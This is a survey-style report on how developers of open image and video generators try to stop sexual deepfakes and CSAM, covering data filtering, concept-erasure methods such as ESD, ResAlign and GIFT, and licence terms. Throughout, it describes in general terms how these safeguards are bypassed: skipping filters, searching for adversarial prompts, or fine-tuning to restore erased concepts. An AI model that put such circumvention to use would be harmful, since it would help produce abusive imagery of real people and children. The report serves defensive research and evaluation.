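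Using glasses as a stand-in for nudity is a more serious limitation. Glasses cover a small part of the face, while nudity changes the appearance of the whole body, and some CSAM does not show a face. If CSAM is harder for a model to generate than the test images, the filter would protect better than the test suggests. It could also be easier, because the web pictures used to train a model may include a great deal of adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check, because that would mean generating illegal pictures.

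Creţu and colleagues counted only the computer's time for fine-tuning, which was under an hour. This leaves out the time a beginner needs to find out what to do and collect the pictures. They reply that tutorials and one-click services have made this easy, but that does not show how many people still give up.

Field data come closer to answering this question. Kamachee and colleagues cite Creţu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can always restore NSFW content, but still conclude that filtering makes misuse substantially harder because users must fine-tune the model first. They point to how few NSFW models people made from Stable Diffusion 2, although other changes in that version may be much of the reason, as the previous section explained.

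The field data and the experiment are compatible, partly because they concern different filters. Removing sexual images from the training data also hinders fake nudes of adults, while removing images of children does not. A filter can also fail against the determined offender whom Creţu and colleagues had in mind and still stop a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate but gives up at the first obstacle. The experiment tested only deliberate attempts, so its results are little guide to Thorn's other aim of preventing abusive pictures that nobody asked for. An open model keeps that protection against unrequested pictures as long as its users don't change the weights.

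Tests of released models provide another kind of evidence. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared images from three versions of Stable Diffusion without retraining them. Version 1.5 produced many unsafe images. Version 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, handled openly sexual prompts better but still produced sexual content in response to some words associated with art. Such a test can show that the filter in a full-sized, publicly available model has gaps. It cannot separate the filter's effect from the effects of other changes between versions, and it covers only the prompts the researchers tried.

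The test also does not show what people will do with a model once they can retrain it. Wu and colleagues found that SDXL, the successor to version 2, was significantly safer at release than earlier versions. Users still made about 100 times as many NSFW-tagged models from it as from version 2.

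## Erasing concepts from a finished model

Users can remove an output filter, and filtering the training data requires training a new model. In 2023 researchers began developing concept erasure methods, which were meant to avoid both problems by changing a finished model's weights.

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) argued that existing methods had failed. Training Stable Diffusion 2 on filtered data took about 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and the model could still draw nudity. They tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 with I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski's research group had collected to measure how often image models produce sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise inappropriate pictures. An automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 of version 1.4's pictures and 417 of version 2.0's. The detector has categories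 for armpits and bellies, so some of these pictures may have been tame. The count for version 2.0 is therefore consistent with users' complaints that it was useless for pornography.

Gandikota and colleagues called their method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). They wrote that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", which would have made an erased model safe to publish, but later experiments contradicted their claim.

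### How Erased Stable Diffusion works

At each step of making a picture, Stable Diffusion estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two estimates is the prompt's pull on the picture. The program multiplies this difference by a number α, often around 7.5, to make the picture follow the prompt more closely:

guided estimate = ε(z_t, t) + α [ε(z_t, t, c) − ε(z_t, t)]

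Here z_t is the noisy picture at step t, c is the encoded prompt, ε(z_t, t, c) is the estimate with the prompt, and ε(z_t, t) is the estimate without it.

ESD trains a copy of the model so that the name of the unwanted concept pulls the other way. The target for the copy is

ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ← ε_θ\*(z_t, t) − η [ε_θ\*(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ\*(z_t, t)]

where θ\* stands for the original weights, which stay fixed, θ for the copy's weights, c for the concept to erase, and η for the strength of the erasure.

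Suppose a developer wants to erase watercolour painting. Each estimate consists of 16,384 numbers, and this example follows one of them, using invented values. The original model estimates 0.30 without a prompt and 0.50 with the prompt "watercolour", so the word adds 0.20. With η = 1, the copy is trained to estimate 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 for the same prompt. In the original model, guidance multiplied the difference by 7.5, giving 0.30 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.80. In the copy, if the estimate without a prompt is still 0.30, guidance gives 0.30 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −1.20. A user who types "watercolour" therefore gets a picture that the program has pushed away from watercolour at every step.

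The method requires no example pictures. In each update, the copy partly draws the concept, the original model makes the two estimates for that half-finished picture, and training moves the copy towards the target. A thousand updates were enough in Gandikota and colleagues' experiments.

The developer also has to choose which weights to train. Changing only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture, removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and had little effect on other painters' styles. Changing the other layers removed parts of his style from every artist's paintings. Gandikota and colleagues therefore trained the cross-attention layers to erase artists' styles and the other layers to erase nudity, which a model may draw even when the prompt does not mention it.

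### Steering while the picture is being made

Schramowski's method, Safe Latent Diffusion, uses similar arithmetic, but applies it while the model is making a picture and leaves the weights unchanged. The program works out which way a set of unwanted concepts would pull the picture, and steers it away from them.

Steering suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, because the company can change which concepts are suppressed, and how strongly, without any training. On a downloaded model, the user's program can skip the steering step, just as it can skip the output filter. ESD changes the model's weights, so the user would have to undo that change.

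### What erasure removed and what it damaged

ESD worked well on ordinary prompts. Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. Stable Diffusion's imitations of five modern artists scored 3.21, while the artists' own pictures scored 3.85. The imitations scored 1.12 after erasure with ESD and 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion. On the I2P prompts, ESD reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

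Stronger erasure removed more nudity but also damaged unrelated pictures. To measure the damage, Gandikota and colleagues used the nudity-erased models to generate pictures of ten everyday things, such as golf balls and parachutes, and checked how often a classifier recognised them.

| Strength of erasure (η) | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
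| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Erasing whole objects was harder. When the researchers erased one of the ten objects, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78 to 13 percent on average for that object, but also from 78 to 63 percent for the other nine. Erasing "church" mostly removed the crosses but left the churches in the images.

### Hidden or removed?

Erasure may remove a model's ability to generate a concept or only teach the model to avoid it, and the two can look the same on ordinary prompts. A model that has lost the ability has to be trained on the concept again to regain it. If the model has only learned to avoid the concept, the ability is still in the weights, and a different prompt, a different random start or some unrelated training may bring it out.

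Tests with unusual prompts suggest that much erasure teaches a model to avoid a concept without removing its ability to draw it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested models from which they had erased guns. The ESD model still drew a gun 2 percent of the time on their basic test, and 47 percent of the time when a program searched for prompts to get past the erasure. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes models that pass a safety test when every image starts from the same random noise, but produce the erased concept from other starting noise, without any trick in the prompt. A developer who tests with only one starting noise may therefore publish a model that fails for many users.

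The clearest evidence that erasure is unstable comes from harmless fine-tuning. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the models on seemingly unrelated pictures. Erased concepts came back, an effect the researchers call "concept resurgence". Li, Xiong and colleagues personalized the gun-erased ESD model on four pictures of a dog, and its rate of drawing guns rose from 2 to 24 percent. The scores on this test are all multiples of 2 percent, so each score probably comes from about 50 pictures, but a jump that large is unlikely to be chance. Their paper also cites several others on the instability of erasure, including *The Illusion of Unlearning* by George and colleagues (2025).

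Pictures of a dog cannot teach a model to draw guns, so the ability must still have been in the weights. The results of retraining on the erased concept itself are harder to interpret, because a model can also learn concepts it never knew, as Stable Diffusion did with the cartoon cat Sprigatito. Determining whether the concept was hidden or removed would then require comparing how quickly the erased model learns it with how quickly a model that had never seen it does.

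In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how much sexual content returned in models that other researchers' methods had made safer. They briefly fine-tuned each model on two collections of harmless pictures, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB, and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows the share of pictures generated from the sexual prompts in I2P that a nudity detector flagged. The original model's share was 36.0 percent.

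| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |

AdvUnlearn was designed to withstand hostile prompts, and it performed best of the three before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, it did worse than ESD, so resistance to hostile prompts does not reliably predict resistance to further training.

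Someone who fine-tunes an erased model to illustrate a children's book may unintentionally end up with one that produces nudity, and has no reason to suspect it. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) notes that this can also happen on services that let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Such a service can at least test the fine-tuned model and filter its output.

### A smaller study with less certain results

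In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Unified Concept Editing, which changes attention weights by direct calculation, to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from FLUX.1-schnell, a newer model from Black Forest Labs. They then fine-tuned the edited models, using 1,220 pictures in the style of the manga *Naruto* for Stable Diffusion. Human annotators, rather than an automatic detector, judged one picture for each of 50 I2P prompts. Stable Diffusion's output filter was on and blacked out some of its pictures.

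| | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then DoRA (a variant of LoRA) | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| FLUX, original | 37 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Edited | 43 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned | 40 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

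He and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakens the safety edit. The unsafe count for Stable Diffusion rose in every case, but the filter also blacked out fewer pictures after fine-tuning. If all seven pictures it had hidden before were unsafe, the edited model had made nine unsafe pictures, more than it made after full fine-tuning or DoRA. Only the LoRA count, 11, is too high to be explained by the change in filtering. The paper's abstract names DoRA as the method that reverses edits most, yet here it left the fewest unsafe pictures of the fine-tuning methods.

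FLUX had no blacked-out pictures to distort the count, but a rise from three to seven in 50 could easily be chance, and He and colleagues do not state how they fine-tuned the model. Their results fit the larger experiments on Stable Diffusion but would be weak evidence on their own, and they do not settle the question for FLUX.

### Why erased concepts come back

Li, Gu and colleagues suggest that the usual methods check only whether the model is safe at its current weights, not at nearby ones. Fine-tuning on any subject changes the weights a little. If harmfulness rises sharply near the current weights, almost any small change can bring the erased concept back.

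Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, look at the information inside the model. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer can use only what the previous one passed on. In the notation of information theory,

I(x; z) ≥ I(x; y)

where x is the input, z the signals in a middle layer, y the output, and I the amount of information that two things share. The inequality runs one way. If the middle layers carry nothing about watercolours, the output cannot either. But the output can be free of watercolours while the middle layers still represent them in full, and then fine-tuning has only to reconnect what is already there.

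Other explanations are more speculative. He and colleagues suggest that the same parts of the network may store both nudity and a drawing style, so that training on the style revives the nudity. Li, Xiong and colleagues attribute the return to attention heads, small units within the attention layers, that fine-tuning tends to leave as they were in the original model. They developed a rival erasure method that leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged. After training on dogs, the resulting model drew guns in 6 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent with no heads protected. Protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, lowered the rate further, to 4 percent. Protecting the most stable heads worked better against hostile prompts, but part of the benefit seems to come from changing fewer weights, whichever they are.

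### ResAlign: rehearsing harmless fine-tuning

Li, Gu and colleagues built a method called ResAlign on their own explanation. During erasure, it simulates what users might do to the model afterwards and penalises any harmful ability that returns. It minimises

H(θ) + α R(θ) + β [H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

where H(θ) measures the harmfulness of the model with weights θ, R(θ) measures how far its ordinary pictures have drifted from the original model's, θ_FT stands for the weights after simulated fine-tuning, and α and β set the balance. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the guidance formula.)

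Suppose version A of a model has a harmfulness score of 0.02 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after, while version B has 0.03 before and 0.05 after (these scores are invented). A ranks better under ordinary erasure, which counts only the score before fine-tuning. ResAlign also counts the increase. With β = 1 and equal drift, A gets 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.30 and B gets 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, so B ranks better.

ResAlign calculates how to adjust the model from only the end point of each simulated fine-tuning run, because tracking every step would take too much memory. It treats that end point as the set of weights that best fits the new pictures while staying close to the starting weights. It also varies the pictures, the fine-tuning method and the length of the runs, so that the model's resistance is not limited to one case. The whole process takes about an hour on one data-centre graphics processor.

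ResAlign cut the share of flagged pictures to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on the two harmless collections raised it to 1.9 and 6.9 percent, far less than with the other methods. The share stayed at or below 0.5 percent in four personalization tests, and it was still low when the researchers applied ResAlign to Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two community models. Variety in the rehearsal mattered most. Without any rehearsal, the share after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7 percent. Rehearsing with fixed pictures and settings lowered it only to 18.3 percent, while varying the pictures lowered it to 3.2 percent.

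ResAlign made ordinary pictures only slightly worse. On FID, a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real photographs (lower is better), it scored 18.2 and the original model 16.9. One version of an earlier method built to resist retraining had scored 47.2. But ResAlign's default version often answers an unsafe prompt, or one close to it in meaning, with a distorted mosaic. For developers who would rather return a decent picture, Li, Gu and colleagues combined ResAlign with ESD's training target. With that combination, 6.1 percent of pictures were flagged even before fine-tuning, and 11.8 percent after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

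Li, Xiong and colleagues independently tested ResAlign in November 2026, although they were promoting their own method. They used ResAlign to erase guns from a model, then personalized the model on the dog pictures in three ways. The model drew guns 4 percent of the time before personalization and 4 to 8 percent after, which supports the main claim for a different concept and a different kind of test. Two other fine-tuning methods, held back for a harder test, raised the rate to 12 and 14 percent. One type of hostile prompt succeeded 36 percent of the time even before any fine-tuning.

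ResAlign also gives less protection against people who deliberately try to restore the erased concept. When Li, Gu and colleagues mixed explicit pictures into the fine-tuning data, harmfulness rose with the share of explicit pictures. Models treated with ResAlign remained much less harmful than those treated with other methods, most of which were nearly as harmful as the original model once a fifth of the data was unsafe. The researchers think perfect resistance may be impossible, because an adversary can teach the model the erased concept as if it were new.

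### GIFT: making a concept hard to relearn

GIFT, by Abdalla and colleagues, is meant to defend against people who deliberately retrain a model on the forbidden concept. An earlier method, IMMA, made the model learn the concept badly, but Abdalla and colleagues found that it also made the model worse at drawing and learning harmless things.

GIFT alternates between two kinds of training. One is ordinary training on safe pictures, to preserve what the model should keep. The other works on the unwanted concept and minimises

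L = L_max + β L_noise

L_max is the negative of the model's usual training error on pictures of the concept, so lowering it makes the model worse at generating them. L_noise measures how far the signals in the network's layers are from random noise when the model processes such pictures. This term follows from the inequality above because it is meant to destroy the information in the middle layers as well as the output. Abdalla and colleagues adapted it from a defence for language models. Here, β sets the weight of L_noise.

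Tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared GIFT with ESD and IMMA, using 26 objects, ten art styles and explicit pictures. An ESD model that had lost Van Gogh's style regained it within 100 steps of retraining and could apply it to new subjects such as a cat. The erased model was about as good a starting point for recovering the style as the original. The GIFT model produced no Van Gogh style until about step 600. After that it began to copy the pictures used for retraining, but it still did not produce the requested cat.

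For explicit content, Abdalla and colleagues report that GIFT still blocked relearning at 2,500 steps, the last point they show. They support this with example pictures and give no count of how often the model failed. They found that a further round of training on harmless scenes improved both the safe pictures and the model's resistance to relearning, but they could not yet explain why.

For objects, GIFT generally protected less strongly than IMMA but kept harmless pictures close to the original model's quality. It handles one concept at a time and requires a representative set of unsafe pictures. Quality may suffer where safe and unsafe pictures look alike, which for nudity could mean pictures of swimmers or classical sculpture. Abdalla and colleagues also warn that more sophisticated retraining might get around GIFT. No one else appears to have published a test of it, which matters because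 ESD looked far stronger in its developers' own experiments than it did later.

### How much protection this gives an open model

Creţu and colleagues' standard is the work of training a model from scratch, which took 1.4 million steps for Stable Diffusion 2.0. GIFT's 2,500 steps are less than 0.2 percent of that. The gap is large even though steps differ in size and the GIFT model might have resisted retraining for longer. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes a retraining method that reverses leading erasure methods, along with a new defence against it. Li, Xiong and colleagues write that no existing method of this kind, including their own, has a general guarantee against someone who trains directly on the erased concept.

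Partial protection is still worthwhile. ResAlign could keep ordinary users from accidentally restoring a model's ability to generate nudity when they retrain it, and several hundred extra training steps might deter someone who would give up after a failed first attempt. But the delay protects the public only until one skilled person finishes the retraining and shares the result.

Erasure can also only restrict users who start from the erased model. As with Stable Diffusion 2's filter, users can avoid it if an unprotected version is available. Researchers have mostly tested erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose original weights are already public.

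## Later open image and video models

Users stayed with the unfiltered version of Stable Diffusion when Stable Diffusion 2 came out, which gave developers a reason to filter less. Stability AI seems to have loosened its filter again for SDXL. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, filters its training data, suppresses sexual content after training and has commissioned outside tests. But most developers of open video models have published almost nothing about such measures, and users have made one of those models, Alibaba's Wan, a main tool for making sexual videos.

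### Stable Diffusion 3 and the distorted bodies

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. Users soon shared pictures of people with missing or fused limbs, often women lying on grass, and many blamed the removal of nudity from the training data. According to the model's technical paper, the developers did use NSFW detectors to remove explicit pictures.

The explanation is plausible, because version 2.0's strict filter had also removed many clothed people. But version 3 also had a new kind of denoising network and a new combination of text encoders, and the released model was much smaller than the largest one in the paper. Any of these could have contributed. Testing the explanation would require two models that differ only in whether their training pictures were filtered, like the pairs that Creţu and colleagues trained to study pictures of children, but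 Stability AI released no such pair.

In October 2024 the company released version 3.5 and admitted that version 3 Medium had fallen short of the company's standards. The model card for 3.5 again mentions filtered training data, along with tests for certain harms, but not how strict the filter was. If the filter was as strict as before, better-drawn bodies in 3.5 would suggest that something other than filtering had caused the distortions in version 3. Without that detail, the claim that filtering caused them remains a guess.

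Version 3.5's licence allows free commercial use by companies with less than $1 million in annual revenue. Stability AI's ban on sexually explicit use took effect in July 2025, after both releases.

### What Black Forest Labs does to FLUX

Robin Rombach and other creators of Stable Diffusion founded Black Forest Labs, which released its first FLUX models in August 2024. Kamachee and colleagues name FLUX and Stable Diffusion as the main image models used to make realistic sexual deepfakes.

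Black Forest Labs filtered several categories of NSFW content out of the training data before the main training of FLUX.1 Kontext dev, an image-editing model from 2025, according to NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev*. It then fine-tuned the model several times to inhibit certain concepts, so that users would find it harder to make NCII or CSAM from a prompt or an uploaded picture. The Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that works against online abuse, helped remove known CSAM from the fine-tuning data.

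Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives a fuller account of FLUX.2, the next generation. The company filtered nudity, pornography and known CSAM out of the data before the main training, partly because a model can combine concepts it learned separately, such as children and sexual content. Like Stability AI with Stable Diffusion 2, it removed sexual images but kept images of children.

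Before releasing five FLUX.2 models, the company hired Cinder, a trust-and-safety firm, to test whether the models would produce NCII or CSAM. The roughly 3,800 prompts included direct requests, disguised requests and attempts to assemble a forbidden picture from harmless parts. Some asked the models to alter an uploaded picture, for example by undressing the person in it. Human reviewers classified the results.

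Fine-tuning against abuse cut successful attacks by 77 to 98 percent in Cinder's tests, which covered versions from before, during and after the fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs also reports that attacks succeeded less than a tenth as often on its models as on other popular open models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

The differences are large, but Black Forest Labs' chart gives each model's failure rate only relative to that of the worst performer, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If attacks on Hunyuan succeeded 60 percent of the time (an invented figure), a model with a tenth of that failure rate would still fail on 6 percent of prompts, or about 230 of the 3,800. A user needs only one prompt that works and can reuse it. The company commissioned the comparison, so an independent repetition would be useful.

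The larger gap is that the tests did not measure what happens when someone fine-tunes the model. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this and expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing that an attacker needs. This is reasonable for a model that saw little nudity in training, because fine-tuning then has less to restore. But suppressing concepts after that training resembles concept erasure, which often fades even after harmless fine-tuning. He and colleagues found that fine-tuning also weakened edits to how SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4 depict objects and people. Cinder's results don't show how much of the 77 to 98 percent would remain after fine-tuning.

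Black Forest Labs also promotes fine-tuning as one of the main uses of its models. In October 2026 it announced an open model that includes a base version "built for fine-tuning", with tools for training LoRAs available from the first day (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). The model runs on home graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. A test of how well it resists retraining would therefore cover what ordinary customers do with it as well as what attackers do.

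FLUX weakens the argument that filtering makes a model unpopular. Users abandoned Stable Diffusion 2, but Black Forest Labs reports that its own filtered models are among the most popular open ones. Although the companies' filters may differ in strictness, a developer can evidently remove much sexual material and still produce a model that people want.

### Licences that require a filter

The licence for the first Stable Diffusion did not mention its safety filter. Black Forest Labs' licences for its most capable open models require users to run filters, some of which the company supplies with the weights. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* let business customers either filter content or have the output reviewed. Its *Usage Policy* bans unlawful use of a real person's likeness and tampering with the marks that identify a picture as AI-generated.

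Black Forest Labs calls its licences enforceable, while Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for open models effectively unenforceable. Whether the terms can be enforced depends on the user. A business that sells FLUX pictures can be found and has something to lose, and Black Forest Labs says it sends takedown requests to businesses and websites that misuse its models. The company has no comparable way to find someone who makes fake nudes at home.

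Not all of the company's open models carry these terms. The original FLUX.1 dev licence allows only non-commercial and non-production use, according to ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences. FLUX.2 dev and the larger of the small "klein" models also have non-commercial licences. But the company released the smallest klein models, with 4 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people make or require a filter.

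Black Forest Labs expected the klein models to be the most widely used on personal computers, and it says they had the fewest vulnerabilities in Cinder's tests. That may justify a freer licence. A freer licence also means that protection for the smallest of these models on a user's own machine depends almost entirely on the weights, and the tests did not measure how well the weights resist fine-tuning.

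A developer can restrict access further by giving the weights only to known customers. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026) offers companies licences to FLUX weights that they can fine-tune and run on their own machines. The developer still cannot monitor every image, but it knows which customers it gave copies to and can hold them to a contract.

### How much outsiders can check

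Black Forest Labs has disclosed more about its safeguards than about its data. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no list of data sources or training code for FLUX.2 dev. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* lists the amount of training data as "undisclosed" and advises users to add their own content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls.

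The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers FLUX 3, which was trained on more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. It describes the image and video collections as "safety-filtered". On illegal and harmful material, it says only that the company uses preprocessing, deduplication and filtering, and refers readers to a separate policy.

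The official form requires only a general description and exempts trade secrets. A developer can therefore fill it in without naming a detector, a threshold or an error rate, details that matter even more in a dataset this large.

### Other open image models of late 2026

The leading open image models change from month to month. On 12 November 2026, MiniMax's H3-Image led the open-weight rankings for generating and editing images, according to 爱范儿's *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026). By 28 November, Ant Group's Ming-Image-0.2-Design had taken the lead for generating images from text, according to Faisal's *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (2026). Ant Group released the model under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and, like Apache 2.0, does not restrict what people make with it.

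Nvidia released a model the same week under a narrower licence, which allows only non-commercial research and evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026). Nvidia's reference set-up uses four expensive data-centre processors, which may discourage casual misuse more than the licence does. By contrast, Martindale's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 runs on a home graphics card and makes a picture in under 30 seconds.

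Nvidia's model also works differently from a diffusion model. It generates a sequence of small units, much as a language model generates words, and a decoder turns them into a picture. Erased Stable Diffusion trains a model to change its estimate of the noise, so that method would need a new training target for Nvidia's model.

These four models came out months after Black Forest Labs published its comparison, so Cinder's results do not cover them. A newer version from the same company may be safer or less safe than the one Cinder tested.

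### Ten open video models

Video models are following the same course as image models, about three years later. To find out which ones people use for sexual content, Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They found ten families, each including its later versions and retrained copies.

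They then considered more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which gave no usable counts. They settled on Civitai, a site that archives Civitai's models, and six forums on Reddit, three SFW and three NSFW, each with more than 100,000 members. For each family, they counted search results and calculated its share of the total for all ten, separately for SFW and NSFW content. The measure of interest is

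ratio = share of NSFW results / share of SFW results

A ratio above 1 means a model is more prominent in NSFW content than its general popularity would predict. Wan 2.x, for example, had 15.79 percent of the results in the SFW forums and 40.08 percent in the NSFW ones, a ratio of 2.54. The table gives both shares and the ratio for the four families that Kamachee and colleagues highlight.

| | Reddit search results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
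|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 15.8%, 40.1% (2.54) | 41.2%, 62.0% (1.50) | 90.6%, 94.1% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24.0%, 45.5% (1.90) | 8.8%, 7.8% (0.89) | no data |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 8.7%, 6.0% (0.70) | 23.7%, 15.9% (0.67) | 3.3%, 4.9% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 10.9%, 0.5% (0.04) | 2.5%, 5.9% (2.33) | 6.1%, 1.0% (0.17) |

Kamachee and colleagues describe all four as disproportionately used for NSFW content, but only Wan has a ratio above 1 on every measure. Its ratio for videos is only slightly above 1 because most videos of both kinds were made with Wan. It accounted for 90.6 percent of the SFW videos, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.10 even if every NSFW video on the site had been made with it.

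Stable Video Diffusion was prominent in the NSFW forums but slightly underrepresented among NSFW models on Civitai. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each had a ratio above 1 on only one of the three measures, and LTX-Video hardly appeared in the NSFW forums. None of the other six families had a ratio above 1 on any measure.

This survey shows more clearly that use was concentrated in a few models than how those models ranked. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86 percent of the results in the NSFW forums, and Wan alone accounted for 62 percent of the NSFW models. If the developers of these two models had made sexual content much harder to generate, they would have affected most of what the survey found, at least until users switched to another model.

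### Why search results are only a proxy

A search result is a mention, a file or a video, depending on the site. A model's NSFW count includes Reddit complaints that it can't draw nudity but omits videos that people make at home and never post, however many there are.

Short names also cause errors. The researchers searched for Nvidia's Cosmos using only the word "Cosmos", which may also match pictures of galaxies on a forum for AI art. Such matches would raise the model's SFW count and could help explain its ratio of 0.01 on Reddit. A search for "Wan" could match posts about Obi-Wan Kenobi, in which case Wan's true ratio would be higher than reported.

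The survey also leaves out videos that people make by animating an image model's output. Kamachee and colleagues say that tools that do this produce a substantial share of AI videos, although they usually take longer and give worse results.

The survey's biggest assumption is that a model popular for NSFW content is also popular for NCII. Kamachee and colleagues did not look for NCII itself, for legal and ethical reasons. They considered whether cartoon pornography might distort the comparison, but saw no video model that people used mainly for that. Realistic sexual videos of invented adults are not NCII either, and the counts can't be used to tell them apart from NCII. The survey covered English-language sites, so it may also miss models that are popular elsewhere.

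### Wan 2.1 and its one-sentence filter

Alibaba reported filtering Wan's training data, but the technical report for Wan 2.1 has only one sentence on the subject: the developers "filter inappropriate content based on computed NSFW scores". Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no reply.

That sentence would be true of very different filters, including the strict one for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the loose one for 2.1. An outsider would need to know the threshold, how often the detector misses explicit material and how much the filter removed to judge Wan's filter. A simple test of the finished model would also help.

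Kamachee and colleagues conclude from Wan's popularity that the filter "appears not to have been a strong safeguard". It did not keep people from using the model for sexual content. The filter may have left enough explicit video in the data for Wan to generate it on release, or it may have worked well until users added the missing material by fine-tuning. The second possibility is realistic because Civitai hosts thousands of LoRAs for video models, including ones that specialise in NSFW content.

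If the filter missed material, the developer would need a better detector or a stricter threshold. If users restored the ability by fine-tuning, a better detector might achieve little, and the developer would need to make the model harder to retrain or ask distribution sites to remove the LoRAs. Because Alibaba published neither its method nor a test, other developers cannot learn from Wan which of these to work on.

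### What the developers reported

Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for all ten families and contacted the developers. Only the team behind CogVideoX replied, and briefly.

| Measure against NCII or NSFW content | Families with any information |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 2 (Wan, in one sentence; CogVideoX, by email) |
| Suppressing concepts after training | 0 |
| Testing for NSFW output | 2 (Cosmos; CogVideoX, by email) |
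| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Prohibiting NCII in the licence | 5 |

None of the developers described testing a model after fine-tuning it on harmful material. Nvidia's report on Cosmos has a paragraph on tests for sexual content and CSAM, but only for the model as released. Users can retrain a model whose weights are open, and such tests don't cover what it could produce afterward.

Developers may have used safeguards that they did not report. CogVideoX's developers filtered their data and tested the model but did not mention either in their report. Some companies may also have published details in Chinese, a language in which the researchers did not search. Kamachee and colleagues suggest that companies may not describe their safeguards because doing so invites criticism of them.

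The safeguards that developers reported were also a poor guide to how people used the models. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections prohibiting NCII, yet the model had the largest share of results in the NSFW forums. Mochi 1's developers reported no safeguards, and its ratio was 0.05 both on Reddit and among the models on Civitai. Mochi 1 may have had an undocumented safeguard, or people who make sexual videos may have preferred other models for their quality or speed. Ten model families are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially when developers disclose so little.

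Kamachee and colleagues recommend testing how models behave when fine-tuned and releasing them in stages, for example by first offering a hosted version or a fine-tuning service. The developer can then see how people try to misuse the model and fix problems while it still controls every copy. These steps take time and money, so they are harder for small companies and universities than for Alibaba.

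### Grok, a closed service that failed

Elon Musk's company xAI keeps the weights of its video generator, Grok Imagine, private, but deliberately allowed it to make NSFW content. Kamachee and colleagues included it for comparison in their Reddit searches in November 2025. It accounted for 12.7 percent of the results in the NSFW forums. Its ratio was 0.58, which they call substantially lower than the 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion.

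Those two ratios are each about 0.55 times the 2.54 and 1.90 in the researchers' main results, as one would expect if the Grok comparison divided raw numbers of results instead of market shares. If so, Grok's ratio would be about 1.06 on the scale of the main results, still well below those of Wan and Stable Video Diffusion but above those of the other eight open families on Reddit. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for closed models than it first appears.

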